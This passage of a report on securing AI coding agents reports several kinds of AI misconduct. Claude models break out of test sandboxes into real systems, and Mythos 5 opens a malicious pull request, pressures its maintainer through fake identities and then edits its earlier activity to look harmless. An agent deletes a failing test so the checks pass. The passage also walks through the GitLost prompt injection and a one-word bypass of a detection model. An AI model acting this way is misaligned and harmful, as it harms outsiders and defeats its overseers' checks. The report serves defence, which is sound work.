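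6. **Integrity filter.** When the agent looks up other comments, the gateway removes those whose authors fall below a set level of trust. In public repositories, only text from owners, members and collaborators passes by default. This filter works on the results of tool calls. The comment that started the workflow takes a different route, from the sanitising step into the prompt, so the filter doesn't appear to cover it.
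7. **Staged writes.** The agent can't add a label itself. It calls a tool that saves the proposed label to a file. When the agent finishes, a program searches its files for the exact values of known secrets and masks them.
8. **Detection job.** A second agent, without write access, reads the proposals, any code changes and the original prompt. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of the project's rules. The workflow continues only if this agent finishes and reports no threat.
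9. **Write jobs.** Separate jobs carry out the approved proposals, each with only the permissions it needs. A third label or a second comment would exceed Ana's limits, and her file doesn't allow pull requests at all.
10. **Logs.** The firewall logs network requests, the model proxy logs requests to the model, and the gateway logs tool calls. Ana can download the records with `gh aw logs` and investigate a particular run with `gh aw audit`.

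If the stranger fools both agents, the direct damage on GitHub is at most two wrong labels and one bad comment per run. But the stranger can post many comments, and each run costs money. The generally available version includes budget controls, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

#### Where the protection has gaps

Most of these layers are ordinary programs that enforce fixed rules, but the detection job depends on a model's judgement. It uses the same AI engine as the first agent with different instructions, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to this job. GitHub's examples are TruffleHog, which looks for leaked credentials, and Semgrep, which looks for dangerous code.

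The model proxy protects the key, but any program running in the agent's container can still send requests through it. GitHub warns users not to rely on the proxy to tell one caller from another. Hostile code could therefore waste Ana's money during a run, but it couldn't steal the key for later use.

A bare container would be safer still, but the agent needs compilers and other tools to work on code. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent mostly read-only access to the runner's file system, with selected folders replaced by empty ones.

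The design may also allow attacks through the cache. In GitHub's diagram of a run, the agent's job saves its cache before the detection job starts. A project that lets its release workflow load that cache could have a problem like Cline's, even if the detection job works perfectly.

Maintainers can bypass the staged writes by adding direct write permissions or custom jobs, which InfoQ notes the protections don't cover. Two projects that use GitHub Agentic Workflows may therefore differ greatly in how much harm an agent could do.

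### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma on 6 July 2026, describes a leak that these defences failed to prevent while the system was still in preview. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, and the agent replied in a comment. Noma's issue, in a public repository, looked like a routine request from a sales executive but included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent read that file and posted its contents in the public comment.

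As in the Invariant Labs demonstration of May 2025, the data went from a private repository through an agent to a public page. This time the agent ran automatically, and GitHub had built defences against this kind of attack. The leaked file was a harmless test document, but the agent could have posted any text that its token allowed it to read.

mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an independent analysis, examined the workflow's settings. They look cautious, with read-only permissions for the workflow's own repository and comments as the only permitted change. But the researchers had also given the GitHub MCP server a token that could read their private repository. The table shows why the other layers didn't stop the leak.

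| Layer | Why it did not stop the leak |
|---|---|
| Role check | The researchers assigned the issue themselves |
| Sanitising | The request was in ordinary English |
| Read-only access | The agent only had to read the private file |
| Firewall | The data never had to leave GitHub |
| Limits on changes | One permitted comment was enough |
| Detection job | It let the comment through |

Levi reports that adding one linking word to the request made the model carry it out instead of refusing. According to mcp.directory, that word also got the request past the detection job. The test used Claude Opus 4.6. A newer model might refuse the request, at least until an attacker rewords it.

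#### The layer that should have stopped it

The token should have prevented the leak. If it had covered only the public repository, GitHub would have refused to supply the private file. The gateway also has a setting that restricts which repositories the agent can read, but in Noma's test it did not exclude the private one.

Some agents need to read several repositories, for example to check whether a change in one will break another. These agents need a rule about where data may go, such as a ban on public comments after the agent has read something private. In March 2026, GitHub announced it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the text. The integrity filter now covers authorship. A rule based on visibility would have stopped GitLost even with the broad token, though it would also have blocked harmless replies by any agent that had looked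 at private code.

Logs can at least reveal such a leak afterwards. mcp.directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that started its workflow. This alert would be useful for a triage agent but would go off constantly for an agent that works across repositories.

#### Whose fault it was

Several developers objected on Noma's test issue that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. The researchers had created a broad token and given it to an agent that answers strangers, and GitHub's documentation advises users to limit access to the repositories an agent needs. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* similarly describes GitLost mainly as a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass through wording.

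mcp.directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it is testing, and that some organisations probably do use one broad token for convenience. Both sides have a point. The developers are right about the cause, and Levi overstates the danger in writing that an attacker only had to open an issue in an organisation that uses these workflows. The organisation must also have given the agent access to private repositories. But a product that runs agents on strangers' text should make this combination hard to set up by accident.

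In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's recommendations, which include giving agents as few permissions as possible and restricting what they can post in public.

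#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note at the time of the disclosure and did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. mcp.directory found no fix in the code. Kiteworks later wrote, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, that GitHub had updated its documentation. This is weak evidence because Kiteworks sells security products and gives no details of the update. Both accounts could be true if GitHub made the change after the first reports.

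DevOps.com's page *GitHub Agentic Workflows* reports that agentic workflows can now run with the built-in workflow token instead of a personal one. This gives maintainers less reason to use broad tokens. An agent with only the built-in token can't read an organisation's other private code, though a maintainer can still add a broader token.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Maintainers can also write security rules into the English part of a workflow file. To find out what they write there, Khelifi and colleagues collected 1,248 files from 276 repositories. They labelled the instructions in a sample by hand and settled on final labels for 288 files.

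| Type of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| The task | 97.6% |
| The expected output | 95.8% |
| How to communicate | 63.9% |
| Safety | 25.0% |
| Defence against prompt injection | 9.4% |

Safety was the least common of the ten main categories. The researchers suggest that maintainers consider adding defences against prompt injection, limits on resources such as time and tokens, and checks on whether evidence is credible.

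A file without safety instructions may still be safe. The researchers labelled only the English text, so they didn't count read-only permissions, network limits or staged writes in the settings above it. A maintainer who relies on those settings may reasonably see no need to repeat them in English.

A short workflow from the project `kubestellar/console`, reproduced in the study, contains both kinds of rule. When somebody assigns an issue to Copilot, an agent adds two labels to show that work has begun. The English text includes an instruction not to post comments. The settings enforce this for staged changes, because they allow labels but not comments. If the agent ignored the instruction and proposed a comment, no job would post it.

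Other rules in the same file are written only in English, such as the rule that the agent should act only if Copilot is the assignee and the issue has the label `ai-fix-requested`. If the agent misreads the issue, or is persuaded by a stranger's text that these conditions hold, it can mark the issue as accepted for work. Neither condition requires judgement, so a line of ordinary code could check both before the agent starts. The settings limit the agent to three labels but don't specify which ones. They also give the agent direct permission to write to issues, a kind of access that InfoQ says the staged design doesn't protect.

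An instruction is weaker than a permission because the model has to interpret it alongside everything else it reads, including text from an attacker. GitHub's servers check a token's permissions without interpreting the issue's text. Fendley and colleagues hijacked the agent in Google's official action for Gemini CLI and obtained credentials, even though its prompt labelled the user's text as untrusted and included a security warning. Google has since fixed the flaw. In the PocketOS case, an agent broke a written rule against destructive commands even though no attacker was involved.

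Written rules also need maintenance. The files in the study had a median length of 556.5 words, and 78.2% of those with at least 120 days of activity were still changing in the fourth month. Of the 365 projects first selected for the study, 108 had at least one workflow that used instructions stored in another repository. Sharing a file this way can spread both its good rules and its omissions to many projects.

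Some rules require judgement and can only be written in English. For example, Ana might want the agent to propose closing an issue only when the reporter has clearly stopped responding to questions. No GitHub permission can express that rule, but she can put it in the agent's instructions, limit the agent to one closure per run, and reopen the issue if the agent gets it wrong.

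## Approving, reviewing and tracing what the agent does

A person can stop an agent at two points, by refusing a command before it runs or by refusing a finished change before it enters the main version. Approving commands protects the machine and whatever the agent's credentials can reach, while reviewing changes protects the code. Neither can replace the other; for example, Ben could read every line of a pull request without learning that the agent deleted a folder on Ana's laptop while writing it.

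### Permission rules for commands

Command-line agents use rules to decide which actions need a person's approval. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* describes the rules in Copilot CLI as of November 2026. In manual mode, the program runs requests it recognises as read-only and asks the user to approve the others. The user can approve a type of request in advance with `--allow-tool` or forbid it with `--deny-tool`, which takes precedence if the two conflict.

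These rules are less precise than they look. Copilot CLI matches `git` and `gh` commands only by their first subcommand, so Ana can allow `gh pr` but not `gh pr create` alone. Allowing `gh pr` lets the agent create, merge and close pull requests. Permission to write to `README.md` applies to files of that name in any folder, and a ban on writing to a file doesn't block shell commands that modify it.

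Copilot CLI can also save approvals for a repository or folder, so they outlast the session. The command `/reset-allowed-tools` clears the saved approvals for the current location. When Copilot CLI runs without a user present, it denies any request that would require asking the user, so a job with narrow permissions may not finish its task.

Users can also skip the prompts altogether. Since June 2026, companies have been able to block this option in Copilot CLI and VS Code, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

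### How often people simply accept

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to pre-approve shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

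Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so Ana would probably be more careful on her laptop. But the stakes were just as low at the start of the session, so they can't easily explain the decline. The decline suggests that each prompt makes people less attentive to the next.

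Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure only how closely they pay attention. Still, reviewing one plan is probably a better use of Ana's time than answering fifty requests to approve single commands.

### Classifiers that approve in a person's place

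In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether each risky action may proceed. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which reading files and editing inside the project folder need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a second model.

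The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action sound reasonable, and the results of tool calls, which could contain injected instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks only those.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
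| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise a force push that overwrites the branch's history.

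After a block, the agent receives the reason for it and looks for a safer method. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program stops.

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

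An outside test of an early version was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in running and deploying software. Many got through as file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Given that ambiguity, 81% isn't an error rate for ordinary work, but it shows how much the published rates depend on the choice of test cases.

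Auto mode is an improvement for someone who already lets the agent run any Python command, because it sets aside broad permissions like that one, but it may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Copilot CLI has a similar feature called assisted approval, and its help text describes the model's judgement as probabilistic.

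### The limits on Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's cloud agent runs commands without anyone approving them, so its safety depends more on the limits on its changes. The table lists those limits, based on GitHub's documentation, and a way to approximate each one for an agent that a project runs itself.

| Limit | Failure it prevents | Replacement for a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push to only one branch | It changes the main version or a colleague's branch | Branch rules that block its account everywhere else |
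| It can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly | It overwrites history or pushes code to another server | A separate program that holds the token and does the pushing |
| It opens drafts and can't mark them ready | Someone merges unfinished work | A program that opens every pull request as a draft |
| It can't approve or merge | It lets its own code in | Required approval by a person, with no exemption for the agent |
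| The person who requested the pull request can't approve it | One person uses the agent to get around a two-person rule | Two required approvals, or a custom check of who made the request |
| Workflows wait for someone with write access | Unreviewed code uses the project's secrets | A fork, or secrets that a job receives only after approval |

GitHub presents only the last of these limits as optional, and repository administrators have been able to remove it since March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval slows down testing. But a workflow runs whatever code is on the agent's branch, and GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. Removing the limit is much less risky for a project whose test workflow has a read-only token and no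 secrets.

The rule that people can't approve changes they requested matters only if the project requires approvals. If `calendar` doesn't require them, Ana can ask Copilot for a change, mark it ready and merge it, and nobody else has to read it.

#### When Copilot reviews Copilot

Copilot code review is a separate feature that comments on pull requests. Since August 2026, it can automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can also let it approve changes. The option is off by default.

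Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that Copilot's approval satisfies a required-approval rule and that GitHub has published no accuracy figures for these approvals. If so, a project that requires only one approval could lose its only guaranteed human review. Before switching the feature on, an administrator should test whether Copilot can approve the cloud agent's own work. Requiring a named person's approval for sensitive files would keep a human check on them either way.

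### Rebuilding the limits with branch rules

An agent that runs on Ana's own machine gets none of Copilot's limits automatically. She can rebuild most of them with a ruleset, a list of conditions that GitHub enforces on chosen branches. For the main branch, these would be sensible:

- Changes arrive only through pull requests, with at least one approval.
- New commits cancel earlier approvals, so the agent can't add code after Ben has approved.
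- The tests and security scans must pass.
- Nobody can force-push or delete the branch.

Rulesets can exempt certain people or roles, so Ana has to make sure that the agent isn't exempt. This is difficult if the agent uses her token, because GitHub treats its actions as hers. With a shared token, Ana also can't approve a pull request that the agent opened in her name, but the agent can approve Ben's pull requests as Ana. If the agent has an app identity instead, GitHub records the app as the author, so Ana's approval counts even though she requested the work. An app's pull requests therefore need a second approval to match Copilot's rule.

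Required checks have a weakness too. In the usual setup, GitHub runs the workflow file from the pull request's own branch, so an agent that can edit workflow files could make the test job do nothing and report success. Leaving the workflow permission off its token prevents this. Ana can also list the sensitive files in a file named `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/.github/    @ana
/AGENTS.md   @ana
```

If she also turns on the rule that requires review from code owners, nobody can merge a change to those files without her approval. GitHub reads the list from the branch that would receive the change, so editing the list on the agent's branch has no effect. GitHub recommends the same protection for files that configure Copilot and MCP servers. Microsoft's *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent* advises labelling agents' pull requests so that people can find and reverse them.

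### What automated checks can and cannot find

According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), Copilot cloud agent checks its own code with security tools that are free and on by default, but administrators can turn each one off, for example if a scan takes too long. Other agents need equivalent checks in the project's workflows.

CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, builds a model of the program and searches it for known vulnerability patterns. For instance, it can detect when text from a web form reaches a database command without protection. The dependency check looks up new packages in GitHub's database of security advisories and flags malware and any vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Secret scanning looks for passwords, tokens and keys.

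In October 2026, GitHub released AI Scan for pull requests, which uses a model to find vulnerabilities that fixed patterns miss. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) says it covers languages that CodeQL doesn't, such as PHP and shell scripts. Its findings are advisory and can't block a merge. It also skips pull requests from forks, which is how most outsiders contribute to open source projects, so it doesn't help maintainers check most of the code that strangers' agents submit.

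Two weeks later, GitHub extended the scanner to existing code (GitHub, *AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026). The standard scan selects files and functions to examine within a time limit (Pogorelec, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026), so a scan without findings doesn't mean that the whole repository is safe.

None of these tools would have caught the double leap day in the calendar program, because a wrong week number isn't a security flaw. The dependency check can't detect a malicious package before someone publishes an advisory about it, and secret scanning won't flag a customer's address in a test file. Some faults appear only under real traffic or when one service interacts with another. Pogorelec cites a study by the monitoring company New Relic in which AI-generated code caused almost twice as many critical problems while running as code that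 engineers wrote and their peers reviewed. The two kinds of code differed in both who wrote them and whether a colleague reviewed them, so the study doesn't show that AI-generated code is worse when it gets the same review.

### Review as the bottleneck

Agents' output can grow much faster than the amount people can read. In an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, also cited by Pogorelec, 40% chose the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. ArmorCode sells security software, and it asked for opinions rather than measuring hours spent on review, but the volume itself is easy to demonstrate.

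*This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of replacing Git for its main repository. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. These figures don't show how Anthropic reviews its changes.

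Asking people to approve fewer commands gives them more pull requests to review. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This may be partly because heavy users are more likely to adopt auto mode, but fewer interruptions should also let agents finish more work.

Rejected pull requests take up reviewers' time too. If a review takes r minutes and a proportion p of pull requests are merged, reviewers spend r/p minutes per merged change. At 20 minutes per review, the 61% merge rate in Microsoft's `dotnet/runtime` means 33 minutes per merged change. For a project that merges only one in ten, it would be 200 minutes, and maintainers might do better to fix the bugs themselves.

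In July 2026, GitHub put stacked pull requests into public preview. They make large changes easier to read by letting developers split one change into an ordered series of smaller ones. Teams previously needed outside tools or manual branch management to do this (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub puts stacked pull requests into public preview*). Reviewers can concentrate on one part at a time, but the total amount of code stays the same.

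Other settings limit who can contribute. A project can temporarily restrict comments, issues and pull requests to people who have contributed before, or to collaborators. It can also permanently prevent outsiders from opening pull requests. These measures reduce the load, but they also turn away newcomers who wrote good fixes by hand.

### Whether projects should accept agents' contributions

Some projects ban AI-generated code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, banned it in 2025 because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the legal status of a model's output was unclear. Other projects accept agents' work on conditions. In the hidden notes that Nakibly and Babo found, projects restrict agents or ask them to identify themselves.

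Maintainers have a good case for strict rules. A stranger can now produce a plausible change in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out whether it is correct. Before agents, the effort of writing a change discouraged people from submitting ones they didn't care about. Reviewing a beginner's work could also help the project later, because the beginner might improve and return. A submitter who has never read the code an agent wrote can't explain it, and may paste the reviewer's questions into the agent.

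On the other side, a correct fix helps users no matter who wrote it, and a small project may have nobody else to write it. Bans are also hard to enforce. Agents' work often carries no sign that an agent did it, so a ban mainly catches people who disclose their use of agents and gives everyone else a reason to hide it. Agents have made useful contributions to `dotnet/runtime`, a large, demanding project, but the project's own team chose the tasks and set up the agent, so those results are weak evidence about unsolicited pull requests from strangers.

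The strongest disagreement is therefore about unrequested work. A project can limit agents' pull requests to issues that a maintainer has marked as open to agents, require a test that fails on the old code, and close any pull request whose submitter can't answer questions about it. These rules don't depend on detecting AI, and they work equally well for careless work by people.

### What the records prove

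When a change causes trouble, Ana needs to know who or what made it. Every Git commit lists an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it. The program making the commit supplies both as plain text. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) warns that an attacker with a low-privilege account could therefore forge commits that appear to come from a trusted maintainer. An agent can also misattribute commits by accident if it runs on a machine where Git is configured with someone else's name.

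| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author, committer and co-author | Whom the commit names | Whether those names are true |
| Signature | Which key signed the commit, and that nobody has altered it since | Who requested the change |
| Pusher | Which account sent the commit to GitHub | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
| Session log | What the agent read, ran and received | What happened outside the session |
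| Audit log | Which account took an action on the platform, and when | Why |

GitHub announced the pusher record on 12 October 2026 and currently offers it only to selected Enterprise customers. It comes with an optional rule that rejects a push if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account that is pushing.

Copilot cloud agent fills in most of these records by default. A self-hosted agent needs its own account, its own signing key and a log stored where it can't edit or delete it.

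A signature can be misleading after a squash merge, which combines a branch's commits into one. GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with its own key, so the "Verified" badge confirms that GitHub made the commit but doesn't confirm who wrote the original ones.

### Tracing one commit

Suppose `calendar` now belongs to a company with access to the new pusher record. A user reports that the program shows 29 February 2100, a day that won't exist, and Ben notices that the test for 2100 is gone. He starts with three commands:

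```
git log --oneline -S "2100" -- tests/test_dates.py
git log -1 --format=fuller 7c1e4d0
gh api repos/{owner}/{repo}/commits/7c1e4d0/pulls
```

The first finds the commit that removed the test, `7c1e4d0`. The second shows its author and committer, and the third finds the pull request it came from. The rest of this invented investigation goes as follows:

1. **Commit.** It names Ben as author and committer, but he doesn't remember it. He signs all his commits, and this one has no signature, so he doubts the name.
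2. **Pusher.** GitHub's record shows that Ana's account pushed the commit. Ana was asleep at the time, but her agent uses her account.
3. **Token.** The company's audit log links the push to a token that Ana created for the agent. Only the agent's machine has a copy, so the agent almost certainly made the push.
4. **Session log.** The agent changed the leap-year code, saw the 2100 test fail, deleted the test and committed. Ben had set up the machine, and Git still had his name in its settings.
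5. **Pull request.** Ana had told the agent to "get the checks to pass". Ben had approved the result the next morning.

The agent deleted the test because Ana's vague instruction gave it a reason to, and Ben missed the deletion in review. The commit lists only Ben, as its author, although he only approved the change.

GitHub's new rule would have rejected this push, because Ben's email address doesn't belong to Ana's account. But correcting the address would have let the push through, and the commit would then have named Ana. If the agent had had its own account, the pusher record alone would have identified it.

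Ben also had to act quickly, because GitHub's audit log keeps Git events for only seven days. The session log matters even more, since it is the only record that the agent deleted the test after seeing it fail. A log on a temporary machine disappears with the machine unless the scaffolding saves a copy elsewhere.

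## When an agent exceeds its task without an attacker

PocketOS's agent deleted the company's production data while trying to finish an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. The most detailed records of this kind of failure come from security tests in 2026, in which models acted against companies and people uninvolved in the tests.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, among runs the first search had missed. Anthropic covered all four in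 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where to look, and the models ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

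| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used a login leaked by one of them | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
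| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |

The 15 systems probably all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, so the number overstates the damage. But one of those companies leaked its credentials during the check, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

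Two of the models had lost their intended targets. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 version accidentally cut off its target by giving it a conflicting network address. Opus 4.7 had attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success before it looked elsewhere. The Opus 4.6 version tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

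A working way to end the task would have helped the research model. Anthropic replayed its run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anyone who gives an agent a task can add a similar instruction with almost no effort.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

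In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The models had been misinformed about the internet, so treating real systems as part of the exercise was arguably excusable. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined, had stopped on its own.

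By September, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models. They read evidence selectively in a way that justified carrying on (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

The evidence for bias is that models judged the same material differently in different contexts. During the incident, Mythos 5 labelled what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When researchers showed each output separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. The research model had a smaller gap, with 31% during the incident and 66% out of context.

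The evidence for recklessness comes from replays, in which the researchers restarted a model partway through its run, changed what it had just read and recorded what it did next.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
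| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, immediately before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Still accessed the company's site in 67%, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | Accessed it in 23%, mostly just reading |
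| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | Never accessed it |

In the first row, the added signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not how often it continued. It noted that its target might be real in 88% of replays with the signs and about 11% without them. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission. When asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

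The research model's good behaviour in July may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted it at the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. It admitted possible harm more often when told its answer was private (27%, against 13%), and tools for reading its internal state found weak hints of doubts it never wrote down. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive and found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

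The operational explanation still holds, because none of the four incidents would have happened if someone had sealed the test environment as intended. The September diagnosis explains why the models carried on once that protection had failed.

Anthropic found no single cause in training for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now thinks that removing tasks designed to teach limits was a mistake and probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on these tasks, including impossible ones that gave a reward only for accepting failure. The second was trained without them and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

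### How often newer models do the same

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

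Anthropic is unsure how well these rates generalise. The model that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower numbers. Nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks with unclear permissions in real work. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The newer models may simply have recognised a simulation. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is better supported than any of the three percentages, since all the models faced the same kind of test.

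A second set of simulations, closer to what Ana's agent does, used tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that an agent couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in the text. This recklessness is therefore not limited to hacking exercises or to one model.

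### A malicious pull request with no attacker behind it

The incident most relevant to code hosting happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

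In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to merge the change. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

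Anthropic found no concealment and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, but AISI's incident included both. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

Difficulty explains only part of this. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the limits.

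*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up replays for AISI in which another model simulated the internet. The researchers had Mythos 5 resume from a summary of its earlier work that they had edited. It continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

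When the researchers instead asked Mythos 5 about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, showed this gap between answers and actions, although its size depended on the wording of the question. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected that it was being tested. Ana therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its next step is safe, because the agent may answer correctly and still act unsafely.

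Anthropic's account of its own models needs an outside check. Järviniemi and colleagues partly provide one, because they found similar faults in a separate incident. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October publication, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is separate from that investigation and is based only on Anthropic's August risk report.

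### What differs in ordinary work

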